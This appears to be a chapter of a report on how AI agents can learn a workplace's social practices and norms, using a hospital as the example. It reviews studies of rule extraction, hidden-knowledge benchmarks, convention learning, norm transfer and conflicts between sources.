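- **Applicability:** Patients who walk in
- **Action:** A nurse must assess the patient's urgency before a doctor sees them
- **Purpose:** To make sure that acute patients get priority

The applicability and action supply most of a norm in the ADICO grammar, but the atom has no separate field for a sanction. The atom also records the purpose, which is useful because a rule's wording often leaves it out. Labels for the process, role or department help an agent find the atom later. In the proposed system, another component compares new atoms with existing ones to find duplicates and conflicts, and a human expert approves any changes.

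Kirchdorfer and colleagues tested the idea with an agent that handles employees' purchase requests. They wrote nine documents for an imaginary company. Five contained 11 purchasing rules, and the other four were about unrelated matters. The agent received each of ten requests four times and had to create a correct order or refuse. The table shows how often it did what the rules required.

| What the agent could use | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
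|---|---|---|
| No company rules | 30% | 30% |
| The five document passages most similar to the request | 70% | 80% |
| Relevant extracted rules | 88% | 95% |

Searching for passages similar to the request failed when a rule applied to everything. The company required every purchase to have a cost centre, the code of the budget that pays for it. This rule was in a finance policy that had nothing to do with notebooks, so when an employee asked for notebooks without giving a code, the search missed the rule and the agent placed the order. This kind of search could also easily miss a hospital's general rules, such as who may give a diagnosis.

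Most of the remaining mistakes with extracted rules were refusals of acceptable requests, which Kirchdorfer and colleagues traced to a rule that the LLM had extracted too broadly. In the triage example, a rule without the words "who walk in" would also apply to ambulance patients. An agent might then send a critically ill patient to wait for a nurse, and a conformance check would count every correctly handled emergency as a breach. People reviewing extracted rules should therefore take particular care to compare the conditions with the original text.

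The results are promising, but the test was small and the researchers wrote both the documents and the correct answers. They measured the agent's decisions, not the share of rules the LLM extracted correctly. They did not test a version in which the agent read all nine documents, because that would be impractical in a large company. With so few documents, that version might have done just as well. Even perfect extraction would produce only the documented procedure.

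### What messages and tickets add

Messages can supply the reasons that logs lack. Suppose a staff member writes, "The request system is down again, just ring neurology." The message describes a workaround and when it is used, and hints that colleagues accept it. A ticket reporting that the triage screen froze from 14.00 to 14.40 could explain why some triage entries appear after the doctor's examination. The compiler could check whether the 15 reversed visits cluster around such failures.

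Van der Aalst and colleagues consider e-mail less useful than structured logs for studying work processes, because it is hard to separate messages about an activity, such as a decision on a loan, from messages about minor details, such as arranging a meeting. LLMs can now read large numbers of messages, but the important conversation may have happened elsewhere. At the nuclear medicine department that Christensen and Hildebrandt studied, the doctor on call sometimes changed a referral after consulting the clinic that had sent the patient. The records might contain the new referral but nothing about the conversation.

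Researchers have also used messages to estimate what people know, which is relevant to the competences in a practice description. Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) collected 27,188 messages that 43 people had sent on Slack over seven and a half years for *Can AI Guess What You Know?*. LLMs listed the skills and topics that each person seemed to know and estimated how well they knew them. Then 27 of the people rated their own knowledge of these items from 0 to 100, without seeing the estimates.

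Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average error, at 21 points, and the other six models had average errors of 23 to 33 points. None of the models was very accurate. If people's ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, guessing 50 every time would give an average error of 25 points, which is lower than the error of five of the seven models. The models were those available in October 2025, and newer ones may do better.

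Having more messages did not reliably reduce the error. Participants had sent between 3 and 10,819 messages each. Errors tended to be large for people with very few messages, but some people with many had errors as large as those of people with a moderate number. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that much of the chat was social or administrative and that people know things they never write about at work. Self-ratings are also an imperfect standard, so some of the error may come from how people rated themselves rather than from the models. A hospital would do better to use chat to find people who seem to know about a subject, such as strokes, and then ask them or check their qualifications.

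### Knowing which record to rely on

An agent with access to every record still has to know which ones the organisation trusts. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated financial technology company with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets, 3,506 recorded calls and 2,367 documents. Each of the twelve agents combined one of six LLMs with one of two programs for using the company's systems. Only one of the programs could run code.

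The agents did well when a question or document stated every rule they needed. Using code, the four strongest models each answered 22 to 25 of the 27 such questions correctly. One question asked what percentage of customers in each size class still had an urgent ticket open, which a script can easily calculate from the full records.

Gruenbaum and colleagues then added eight questions that depended on hidden knowledge, meaning facts that no question or document states but that other data implies. One question was what discount the company owed a customer for poor service. The contract record listed the discount as zero, but on a recorded call a salesperson had promised five percentage points for every month in which the customer reported an urgent problem, up to fifteen. The customer had reported urgent problems in four months, so the right answer was the maximum, 15%. An agent had to find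 the promise among the calls, count the months in the ticket system and take the dates from the contract.

Each agent tried each question three times. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 18 correct answers in 24 runs without code and 15 with it. GPT-6 Astra got 13 and 12, and none of the other four models got more than 6 with either program. Results varied greatly with the kind of hidden knowledge:

| What the agent had to work out | Questions | Correct runs, all agents |
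|---|---|---|
| A rule that someone mentioned on a recorded call | 4 | 54 of 144 |
| The calculation rules behind an old report | 1 | 12 of 36 |
| Which of two sales systems held the official figure, when a field named the right one | 1 | 7 of 36 |
| Which of several similar records was the right one, with only dates and similar clues | 2 | 1 of 72 |

One of the two hardest questions was which of several renewal offers a customer had signed. Each offer gave the last day its price was valid, and only one was still valid on the day of signing. The other question was which engineer had the most planned work, when the company had an old project plan that was no longer updated and a new one in use.

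The strongest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, showed no sign of difficulty with these two questions. They made fewer searches on them than on any of the other six and never declined to answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues say this pattern fits an agent that opens the obvious record, finds a plausible value and stops searching. The same habit would be dangerous in a hospital, where an agent might take a specialist's availability from an official schedule that everyone on the ward knows is out of date.

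The test covers only one generated company, and nobody has measured how well people would do using the same systems. Eon, which employs the researchers, developed the benchmark. The promise about the discount was slightly artificial, because a program had added it to the end of an unrelated call. These limits make the exact scores uncertain, but one correct answer in 72 runs is too few to attribute to chance.

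Gruenbaum and colleagues describe the missing knowledge as a handful of facts that employees learn in their first weeks, such as which system holds the official figure. Collecting these facts in a hospital should take little time. An interviewer could ask a recent hire, "When the schedule and the whiteboard disagree, which do you believe?" and enter the answer under resources in the practice description. Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest giving agents a written store of these facts, but have not yet tested how much it would help.

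## Learning a new practice from practices already known

A hospital that has described its emergency department should not have to start from an empty template when it turns to an outpatient clinic, where patients come by appointment and go home afterwards. Dignum suggests this kind of reuse but does not explain how it would work. A workable procedure would have five steps:

1. Recognise which known practice the new situation resembles.
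2. Match the roles, objects and stages of the known practice to those of the new one.
3. Keep the parts that still serve the same purpose.
4. Change or drop the parts that do not, and list the fields that the old practice cannot fill.
5. Check the result by asking people, or by acting only where a mistake would do little harm.

The clinic cannot count as another instance of the emergency department's practice, because Definition 33 requires identical norms and the clinic's differ. The compiler first has to work out a more general practice that covers both. Larsen and colleagues illustrate the difference between general and specific practices with greetings. The generic practice of greeting indicates only when a gesture is due, while a more specific one indicates which gesture to use, such as a bow in Japan or a hug between good friends. For the two hospital departments, the generic practice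 might be "getting an expert's opinion on a patient".

Larsen and colleagues also point out that a handshake is both a kind of greeting and a part of a meeting. This distinction affects how much of a description can be copied. A specific kind of consultation can start as a full copy of the generic practice, whereas a part, such as registering a patient, brings only its own stages and rules.

### From the emergency department to an outpatient clinic

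The table adapts the emergency department's description to an invented neurology clinic. The clinic's details are plausible guesses that staff would have to confirm.

| Field | Emergency department | Outpatient clinic | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Junior and senior doctors, acute and scheduled patients | Junior doctors, specialists, receptionist, scheduled patients | Change |
| Actors | Staff on shift and patients who arrive | Staff and patients on the day's list | Replace |
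| Resources and places | Scheduling system, emergency ward, MRI room | Same system, consulting rooms, waiting room | Keep the system, change the places |
| Affordances | A telephone reaches a specialist | The specialist is next door, so a knock does too | Add |
| Purposes | Diagnosis, teaching | The same, plus following an illness over time | Keep and add |
| Values | Timeliness means a short stay | Timeliness means keeping to the appointment | Keep the word, change its meaning |
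| Counts-as rules | A senior doctor's call counts as a request | A family doctor's letter counts as a request | Replace |
| Plan pattern | Arrival, check-up, second opinion | Arrival, check-up, specialist's opinion, next appointment or discharge | Keep the order, add a stage |
| Norms | Acute patients go first; junior doctors may not diagnose | Patients go in order of appointment; the rule on diagnosis is unknown | Replace the first, ask about the second |
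| Strategies | Senior doctors telephone specialists | Junior doctors may knock between patients | Ask |
| Start and end | An acute patient arrives; the patient has a treatment plan | The appointment begins; the patient has a plan or another appointment | Change |
| Possible actions | Waiting, telephoning, stating a diagnosis | Also booking, cancelling, writing to the family doctor | Keep and add |
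| Competences | Doctors have medical expertise; patients can wait | The same, though some patients must get back to work | Keep the first, check the second |

Few rows stay the same, but the old description still saves work because it lets an interviewer ask specific questions instead of open ones. "In the emergency department, junior doctors may not give a diagnosis. Is that true here?" is easier for a doctor to answer than "What are your norms?"

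The norm that acute patients go first is the easiest thing to transfer wrongly from an emergency department to an outpatient department. Emergency departments put acute patients first because they may get worse while they wait. An agent could overlook this reason and match "acute patient" to "patient with the most serious illness", since both departments have doctors, a queue and patients who differ in how ill they are. It would then move a man with advanced Parkinson's disease ahead of a woman with occasional migraines, even though his illness will not change in the next half-hour and she has taken the morning off work for her appointment.

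An agent can transfer a norm correctly if the practice's description records the reason for the norm as well as its wording. A patient who suddenly loses the ability to speak in a clinic's waiting room needs help at once, whatever time his appointment is. The emergency practice applies even though he is in the clinic.

### Recognising which practice is under way

The agent can make this switch only if it notices that the situation has changed. Dignum listed matching perceptions to the components of a practice as future work in 2018 and again in 2022. His examples show how a practice can direct attention once someone recognises it. A customer entering a shop looks for a salesperson, and a speaker entering a lecture room looks for a projector and a cable.

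The same habit can reinforce a mistake. An agent that mistakes the neurology clinic for an emergency department will look for an acute patient, and it will probably find someone in the waiting room who looks ill enough to seem like one. It would do better to look for things that distinguish the two practices. White coats and waiting patients fit both, but appointment letters suggest a clinic and ambulance crews suggest an emergency department.

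The care robot that Cranefield and Dignum simulated uses a much simpler method. At regular intervals, it goes through its list of known practices and checks the conditions for each. For the morning routine, the robot must be in the patient's home before a certain time, and there must be coffee pods, a pod machine, pills and a newspaper subscription. If the practice it is following still fits, the robot continues with it. Otherwise it picks the first practice on the list whose conditions all hold.

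The robot then suspends any plans of its own that have the same goals as the practice, so it does not try to wake the patient twice. It starts on the landmarks that have no predecessors. If a landmark includes an action for the robot, the robot searches its existing plans for one that contains this action and reaches the landmark's goal. When the goal is reached, the robot moves on to the next landmarks. If the practice's conditions stop holding, the robot should abandon the landmarks and can return to its suspended plans.

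This works well for following a practice but poorly for recognising one, because every condition has to hold. If the coffee pods ran out, the morning routine would no longer fit, even though the robot also has a plan for making instant coffee. The robot would then fall back on its ordinary plans and shake the patient awake instead of opening the curtains. The simulation also gives the robot its facts directly, so the robot never has to identify a pill box or tell whether a man in bed is asleep.

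A physical robot faces those problems too. In a project described on AI4Europe, a European platform for AI research, Umeå and Örebro universities used the humanoid robot Pepper to explore the practical obstacles to using social practices in robotics. The scenario was simple and the project's summary reports no results, so the project shows only that researchers are interested in the problem. A related project, AI4Europe's *socially aware interactions*, produced a prototype dialogue system that chooses responses using social practices, identities, values and norms. People define those practices in advance, so this system does not learn them either.

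### Reusing the most similar case

Case-based reasoning is the most direct way to reuse experience. A program describes the current problem, retrieves the most similar case from its memory, reuses the solution that worked, revises it to fit, and stores the result if it differs enough from stored cases to be worth keeping. In a hospital, each case could be one consultation.

Dignum objects that a small difference can change the right action. In his example, it is 8.30 on a school morning, there is no frost, traffic is heavy, the temperature is 6°C and the car has ten litres of fuel. The program finds a stored morning that is almost identical, except that it was 8.50 and the family was late, so the parent drove fast. Today there is no reason to hurry. A person sees this at once, but it is hard to write an algorithm that revises plans correctly in general. Covering every important difference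 takes a very large memory of cases, and in fields such as crisis management, nobody can build one by trial and error because the errors are too serious.

The objection is strong against a program that gives every fact equal weight. It is weaker if cases include reasons, since a program can use "drove fast because they were late" to avoid choosing to drive fast when nobody is late. But a reason helps only if somebody recorded it. If the records of past telephone calls to specialists omit how long the next patient could safely wait, no measure of similarity can take that into account.

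Cases have one advantage over a general description: a program can store an unusual event, such as the day when a surgeon happened to be standing at the emergency department's door, without changing the plan pattern for every other day. It makes sense to keep such events as cases alongside the description, and to use them as prompts for questions rather than as instructions.

### Matching relationships instead of features

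Kenneth Forbus and colleagues at Northwestern University have long worked on programs that reason by analogy. The programs follow the psychologist Dedre Gentner's 1983 theory that a good analogy matches the relationships in two situations more than their superficial features. One program quickly searches for cases that contain similar things, then aligns the best candidates with the new situation in detail. It infers that relationships found only in the old case may also hold in the new one.

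For the emergency department, the relevant relationships might be:

serious illness → waiting makes it worse → the patient goes first

In the clinic, the program would find serious illness but no evidence that waiting makes it worse. The last step would then lose its support, giving the agent the warning it needs. But if the compiler had written only "serious illness → the patient goes first", the program would have carried the mistake over without warning. A program that reasons by analogy therefore needs descriptions that include reasons, which are among the hardest things to get from observation and event logs.

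The quick search favours cases that contain the same kinds of things, even if their structure differs. For the clinic's queue, a bank that sees customers by appointment may be a better model than an emergency department, but the search could easily miss the bank because it contains no doctors. Later programs from the same group merge similar cases into generalisations, in which shared relationships count for more than details found in only one case. These generalisations are close to what Dignum means by a generic practice.

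Communities also differ in which cases are familiar to them. Dehghani (2009) ran experiments with Iranian and American participants on how people apply their culture's well-known stories to moral decisions. He then simulated the results with MoralDM, a program that uses analogy. His work offers a mechanism for transferring a practice but does not test such a transfer, because it concerns individual moral choices.

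### Combining inherited norms with local instructions

If the clinic's staff start correcting the norms the agent brought from the emergency department, the agent needs a way to decide which statement applies. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) provides one. In its example, Karli says, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she says that the agent may tell her husband what prescriptions she is taking. Later, she asks for her children to know about her health conditions.

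In the more cautious version of their logic, whatever Karli has not permitted is forbidden. Olson and colleagues prove three results for statements that apply in the same situation:

- A permission makes an exception to an earlier ban if it covers the same behaviour or a narrower kind.
- A ban cancels an earlier permission if it covers the same behaviour or a broader kind.
- A ban on a narrower kind of behaviour limits a broader permission, whichever came first.

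Under these rules, the order in which the clinic's agent learns practices matters. Suppose the agent inherits the emergency department's ban on junior doctors giving diagnoses, and the clinic then tells it that they may confirm a diagnosis a specialist has already made. The agent correctly treats this as an exception. If it had learned the clinic's rule first and loaded the emergency department's description afterwards, the general ban would have overwritten the exception. The agent should therefore load generic practices before it learns local ones.

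The third result can leave old bans in force. If the emergency department banned same-day changes to appointments, and the clinic's manager says "You may move appointments", the inherited ban still applies. Somebody has to lift it specifically, but the manager may not know it exists. An agent should therefore show staff a list of the bans it has inherited.

Two features of the method limit its use for a whole practice. First, it uses norms only to limit what the agent may do, so "You must share my health conditions" allows the agent to share them but does not prompt it to do so. A clinic's duties would need another mechanism. Second, the logic tracks the wishes of one person, whose latest statement is usually the best guide, but the latest statement is a poor guide when a receptionist contradicts a consultant.

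### Starting with what other communities do

An agent can also use what it knows about other workplaces as a starting estimate. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) begins with a visitor entering a cafeteria in an unfamiliar country. The paper treats norms and personal desires as rival causes of the behavior the visitor sees, and updates the probability of each. Experience of other cafeterias could supply the starting probabilities.

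The earlier example of junior doctors who use a form or a telephone shows how much this could help. Each form multiplied the odds of a norm requiring it by 1.9, and each call multiplied them by 0.1. Now suppose the agent has descriptions of eight other departments, six of which have the norm. A simple estimate for the next department, which avoids certainty after a few cases, is

(departments with the norm + 1) / (all departments + 2) = 7/10

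The starting odds are then 7 to 3 instead of 1 to 1,000.

| Observations in the new department | Starting at 1 to 1,000 | Starting at 7 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 70% |
| 3 forms | 0.7% | 94% |
| 1 call | 0.01% | 19% |

Three observations make the second agent fairly confident, but a single call is enough to make it doubtful. A stronger starting belief takes longer to correct if it is wrong. If the agent knew of 98 departments and all had the norm, it would start out 99% confident, and one call would lower this only to 91%.

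The calculation also assumes that the new department is like the old ones. Eight emergency departments may be a poor guide to a clinic, and eight departments in one hospital may all follow a single policy. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) avoids starting probabilities, partly because it is unclear where they would come from. Its program learns norms from sentences and records separately how common a behaviour is and whether people ought to do it. It combines the evidence using Dempster-Shafer theory, which can leave some belief uncommitted.

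Suppose the agent gives the emergency department's ban on diagnosis a weight of 0.4 as evidence about the clinic, and leaves 0.6 uncommitted. A clinic nurse then says that junior doctors may diagnose, and the agent gives her statement a weight of 0.7. The two sources conflict in 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 of the combined weight, so the theory discards that part and rescales the rest:

- May diagnose: (0.7 × 0.6) / 0.72 = 0.58
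- Must not diagnose: (0.4 × 0.3) / 0.72 = 0.17
- Uncommitted: (0.6 × 0.3) / 0.72 = 0.25

The agent gives the nurse's statement more weight than the inherited rule, but it can still tell that a quarter of its belief is uncommitted and that it should ask someone else. The method shows how much the agent doesn't know, but choosing the weights still takes as much judgement and guesswork as choosing starting probabilities would.

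*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) tests when norms pass from one generation of agents to the next in simulated communities whose members assume that they share norms. Newcomers in these simulations learn the norms of the community they join. Carrying norms to a different community is harder, because the agent also has to work out which ones no longer apply.

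### Language models as a store of generic practices

Before LLMs could describe everyday situations fluently, researchers collected knowledge about these situations in databases. NormBank, which Caleb Ziems and colleagues published in 2023, contains about 155,000 norms tied to settings, roles and other circumstances. For example, it covers what a waiter or a customer may do in a restaurant. An LLM can now draft a description of almost any familiar workplace, including those that no database covers.

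This makes some of the adaptation above unnecessary. An LLM asked to describe an outpatient clinic would probably write that patients go in order of appointment, because its training text includes many clinics. It would be less likely than a program that knew only about emergency departments to wrongly rank patients by how ill they are. But its draft would still describe a typical clinic, and the compiler needs to know how this one differs.

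Recent tests, including NormGym and the simulated financial company, suggest that models find the local part difficult. In the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, newcomers who had only a memory of past discussions answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly.

NormGym and the experiment with newcomers both used arbitrary norms, though, so knowing generic practices could not help. No experience of other groups would suggest that messages must contain the word "gramblix". In real workplaces, most practices are ordinary and some are local. A fair test of transfer would give the model a familiar kind of workplace and measure whether it learned the local practices while keeping the generic ones that still applied.

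### PRAXIS: learning conventions by doing the work

Software projects are an example of such workplaces. Most of the code follows general principles that an LLM already knows, but each project also has unwritten conventions. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds these conventions by having an agent practise on the project.

In one of their examples, an agent had to write a function that sets up a search system. Its code ran without errors but failed every test. The project wrapped users' questions in a standard template, so the function had to wrap the stored documents in the same way, and it did not. The function also had to register its language model in a shared directory so that other parts of the program could find it. The agent had access to all the code but never looked for either convention. The second convention resembles a hospital secretary's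 expectation that doctors will warn her about delays. In both cases, somebody else's work depends on a step that the immediate task does not seem to need.

PRAXIS works as follows:

1. It selects existing functions that contain the project's own rules or have many connections to other code.
2. It removes the body of a function and asks the agent to write it again from a description.
3. It runs the new version and the original on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ. The agent has up to three rounds of revision, and sees the original if it still fails.
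4. An LLM turns the differences into short notes. Each note says when it applies, what the convention is, where the evidence came from, and how confident the system is.
5. It attaches each note to the relevant function and, where appropriate, to connected functions up to four links away.
6. When an agent later opens or edits that code, sufficiently confident notes appear automatically.

An agent does not search a handbook for a convention it has no reason to suspect exists, and the last step addresses this problem. A hospital could do the same by attaching the rule about same-day changes to the screen where an agent moves appointments.

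Jiang and colleagues tested PRAXIS on code from 25 real projects, using separate functions for practice and evaluation. The table shows how often the finished code passed every test.

| Agent program | Model | Without PRAXIS | With PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| OpenHands | Qwen3.6-Plus | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| SWE-Agent | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.0% | 35.1% |

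With DeepSeek-V3.2, the best competing system passed 27.5% of the 131 tasks, and PRAXIS solved six more. With Qwen3.6-Plus, PRAXIS solved only two more than its best competitor. The gain with GPT-5.5 is far too large to dismiss, but a project could not count on a gain that large with another model. On a separate set of bug-fixing tasks in scientific software, PRAXIS raised the success rate from 27.2% to 31.2%.

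Replacing practice with notes taken directly from the source code lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 32.1% to 27.5%. This supports the idea that trying to do the work reveals things that reading does not. But removing any one of the other main components lowered the score almost as much, and these weaker versions differ by only one or two tasks.

Two engineers also rated 75 of the notes, giving an average of 4.28 out of 5 for truthfulness and 3.62 for how well the evidence could be traced. The system's own confidence agreed fairly well with their ratings (a correlation of 0.75). That confidence may be too high when two notes state the same convention, because PRAXIS combines their scores as if they were independent, and two notes by the same LLM could easily share a mistake. For example, two notes at 0.6 become one at 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, which is above the threshold of 0.7 for showing a note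 to an agent.

A hospital could let an agent practise on past consultations, since it has no original function to compare the agent's attempts with and cannot let it practise on patients. The agent would see what a doctor knew at the time, propose the next step, and then learn what the doctor did. Whenever the two differed, an interviewer could ask the doctor why. Unlike a failed software test, a difference would not show that the agent was wrong, since calling a specialist and booking an appointment with one may both have been acceptable. The exercise would mainly help the interviewer find questions to ask.

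### Has anyone learned a whole practice this way?

Nobody appears to have shown an AI system learning a full practice description from generic ones. Dignum reported only preliminary work on this in 2022, and Cranefield and Dignum did not address learning practices in their work on a robot. The other methods each supply one part: norms, a likely analogy, or conventions attached to a piece of code. None produces all of the roles, purposes, counts-as rules and plan pattern of a new workplace.

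A good first experiment would compare three ways of describing the clinic. One team would start from scratch, a second would adapt the emergency department's description, and a third would start with an LLM's draft of a typical clinic. Clinic staff would correct all three descriptions without knowing which was which, and the researchers would count the errors in each and the hours of interviews it required. If the description based on the LLM's draft needed no more correction than the adapted one, the hospital could stop adapting descriptions from other departments and spend its time asking about local differences.

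## Settling conflicts between sources and excluding harmful practices

A compiler who interviews staff, watches some shifts and reads the log will usually find that the three accounts differ. Hand hygiene in hospitals, which researchers have measured in all three ways, shows how large the differences can be. In *Do task and item difficulty affect overestimation of one's hand hygiene compliance?*, Lamping, Tomsic and colleagues (2022) surveyed 318 physicians and nurses at six German hospitals. Physicians estimated that they disinfected their hands 93% of the time before sterile tasks such as changing a dressing, but observers on ward rounds saw them do so 32% of the time. Nurses also estimated 93%, but observers recorded 56%, so interviews alone would have missed a large difference between the two roles. The comparison is rough, because only about 30% of eligible staff answered and the observers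 did not follow the same individuals.

The observers' figures were probably too high as well. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) compared observation in a German intensive care unit with data from dispensers that logged every use. Staff followed the rules 70% of the time while a student openly watched them. They used the dispensers less on days without an observer, and the researchers therefore estimate a true rate of 53%. (The published hourly averages, 3.9 uses per patient with an observer and 2.6 without, would imply a rate nearer 47%.) A well-known hygiene specialist observing the same unit over the years had recorded 80% to 85%. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports a similar pattern in Brazil, with rates of 56% and 65% when people were watching and 40% when only sensors were.

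The log is not always the best source. The German dispensers recorded when somebody used them but not when somebody should have, so the researchers needed the observer's count to calculate a rate.

### Four kinds of conflict in the 15 reversed visits

Some apparent conflicts are only gaps. Researchers who combine methods often sort their findings into agreement, partial agreement, dissonance and silence, as in *Implementation and acceptability of high efficiency particulate air filters*, a study of care homes. Silence means that one source has no information on the matter. If a doctor describes telephoning a specialist and the log contains no call, this is silence, and the doctor's account stands. But if a nurse says that triage always comes first and the log shows that the doctor came first in 15 of 100 visits, the two sources conflict.

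Once the compiler has ruled out late data entry, the conflict could be of four kinds:

| Kind of conflict | What it would look like | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Shown one of the visits, the nurse says, "Oh, that was an ambulance patient" | Add the exception to the norm's condition and check it with another nurse |
| Difference between roles or sites | Doctors say they may start early and nurses say they may not, or two doctors account for most of the visits | Record each view under the role or site that holds it |
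| Change over time | All 15 visits took place after the department lost its second triage nurse | Ask whether the change is permanent, and date the entry |
| Departure people prefer not to admit | Staff deny that it happens, and it stops when an observer is present | Ask about the situation instead of the person, in confidence |

It makes sense to check dates, doctors and sites first, since that requires only the log, and then to show staff particular visits. The compiler should suspect concealment last, partly because a doctor who says "always" may believe it. Lamping and colleagues point out that people who don't know their own performance tend to guess something close to an average, so they overestimate most where they do worst. Their data fit this explanation but cover only five types of occasion.

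If staff seem reluctant, the compiler can ask, "What would a doctor here do if triage had a forty-minute queue?" Some conflicts will remain. The description should then give both accounts and their sources, without averaging them or adopting the majority's. An entry such as "nurses say never, doctors say when there is a queue, 15 of 100 visits" signals to an agent that it should ask before acting. *Electronic screen technology use and connection to nature in Canadian adolescents* sets out a six-step procedure for comparing sources that ends with taking the results back to the people concerned, which would also suit a hospital.

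### Measuring agreement with short scenarios

Interviews with three doctors and three nurses can reveal a disagreement but are too few to show how widespread it is. A vignette survey can show this by asking many people to judge the same short scenarios. The hospital's first might be: "A patient with a sprained wrist is waiting for triage. There is a queue. A senior doctor is free and examines her now. Is this acceptable?" Each of the other versions changes one feature, so that the doctor is junior, the patient has chest pain, or there is no queue. If people accept the first version but reject the one without a queue, the queue justifies the departure from usual practice.

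This becomes impractical when there are many features, because the combinations multiply, so researchers pick the features of each scenario at random and separate their effects statistically. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used this method for seven features with 10,080 possible combinations. Its survey is based on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its context. The theory describes a flow by the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the conditions for sharing it, such as consent.

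The participants, 300 American ChatGPT users, each read 30 scenarios in which somebody had shared their ChatGPT conversations, and rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate this was. The average rating was 37.6. Collecting the data without telling people lowered the rating by 4.2 points compared with asking for consent, while telling them without asking was about as acceptable as asking. Leaving in identifying details lowered the rating by 2.0 points, and not anonymising the conversations lowered it by 1.4. The purpose, the topic of the conversations and the country had no detectable effect, and neither did the recipient, with a hospital rated no differently on average from an insurance company.

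This could mean that people don't care who receives their conversations, or that some trust hospitals more and others trust them less, so the effects cancel out. Tran and colleagues did not test for these opposing groups. The ratings had a standard deviation of 31.3 points, so people or scenarios differed far more than the small average effects suggest.

An invented example from the emergency department shows what an average can hide. Suppose 50 doctors and 50 nurses judge the scenario with the sprained wrist, and 90% of the doctors but only 10% of the nurses accept it. Overall, half the staff accept it, which looks like general uncertainty. If a share p of a group accepts a scenario, the chance that two of its members give the same answer is

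p² + (1 − p)²

Two doctors give the same answer with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, as do two nurses. For a doctor and a nurse, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. The department has two clear norms, and an agent that treated the matter as a toss-up would be wrong about almost everyone. The hospital should therefore report the answers by role and look at how they are distributed. Roles may not be the right groups, so it also helps to check whether people who agree on one scenario agree on others.

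Individuals differ too. *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 14,850 yes-or-no judgements from 169 people about sharing private information in 60 situations. Almost exactly half the answers were yes. Acceptance fell from 74% for vague, anonymous disclosures to 29% for detailed ones that named the person. LLMs predicted a person's answers more accurately, by up to 11.4 percentage points, when they were also given that person's answers to six other scenarios. A group norm therefore misses real differences between people, although even the best model got more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

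Results from one setting may not hold in another. In *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018), consent, notification and emergencies each changed the acceptability of sharing data from household devices in at least 85% of comparisons, but anonymity did so in fewer than 10%. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) warns that rating scales are too coarse to separate similar cases and that scenarios convey trade-offs poorly. For example, a doctor may approve of examining the sprained wrist early without thinking of the patients who then wait longer, so the scenario should mention them. People also may not do what they approve of, as the hand hygiene figures show.

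### Who decides which practice the agent follows

A survey can show that doctors and nurses disagree, but not whose view should prevail. The case for letting the staff decide is that they know the exceptions, have to work beside the agent, and will have to repair the damage if it follows a rule they know is unworkable. But a practice that suits the staff may be bad for other people.

Managers are responsible for the results, can see effects on other departments, and can change the staffing that made a workaround necessary. But they may misunderstand the work, like the NYNEX managers who mistook legitimate orders for human errors.

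Patients bear the consequences of practices they did not help create. When doctors agree that telephoning a specialist works well, the patient whose appointment is delayed as a result takes no part in the discussion. However, patients know little about what happens outside their own visits, and those who volunteer for a committee may not be representative.

Supporters of negotiation argue that each group has information the others lack, and that people are more willing to follow a decision they helped to make. Participatory design, which grew out of work with Scandinavian trade unions in the 1970s, is based on this idea and involves a system's future users in designing it. The main objection to negotiation is that the most powerful participants can dominate.

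*'It just wasn't going to be heard'* gives some support to the objection. It compared ways of involving people with diabetes and healthcare professionals in planning research. In interviews, both groups said their separate meetings were open and honest, but that they felt uncomfortable in the combined one. An observer also noticed that people there seemed reluctant to say what the other group should do. Yet in the questionnaires, participants reported feeling comfortable in all three meetings, so their discomfort would not have shown up in the forms alone. The study concerned research planning, not the norms of an AI system, but it is a good reason to hear doctors, nurses and patients separately before bringing their positions together.

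*A/IS culture and context*, which reproduces guidance from the engineering organisation IEEE, recommends that the norms built into a system represent vulnerable groups as well as the dominant one. It also recommends that human rights limit which norms designers may include, and that designers consult the community openly when they change a norm or settle a conflict between norms. It gives no evidence of how well these recommendations work.

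It is reasonable for the people who do the work to judge whether a description of a practice is accurate, and for a named manager to decide which practices the agent should follow, within the law and after hearing from staff and patients. The manager should publish the reasons so that a nurse or patient who disagrees knows what to challenge.

### Describing a practice without endorsing it

The two decisions need separate entries in the description. One records that doctors sometimes start before triage. The other specifies whether the agent should do the same, expect it from others without doing it, or raise it with somebody. Deleting a harmful practice from the description would make the agent fail to predict what its colleagues do.

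Frequency is a poor guide to which practices an agent should copy. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues observed 272 Dutch nurses giving medication (*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, 2020). The nurses were supposed to scan the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine so that a computer could check that they matched. In 62.7% of 5,793 administrations, they used at least one workaround, such as not scanning at all or scanning medicines for several patients at once. An algorithm that defines a norm as what most people do would learn to skip the safety check. The same team had earlier found that these workarounds were associated with medication errors.

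The agent should not copy the nurses' workarounds, but blaming the nurses would overlook a likely cause, which is how many patients each nurse has. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when each nurse had six or more patients as when each had five or fewer. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the entry on these workarounds should go to whoever sets staffing levels.

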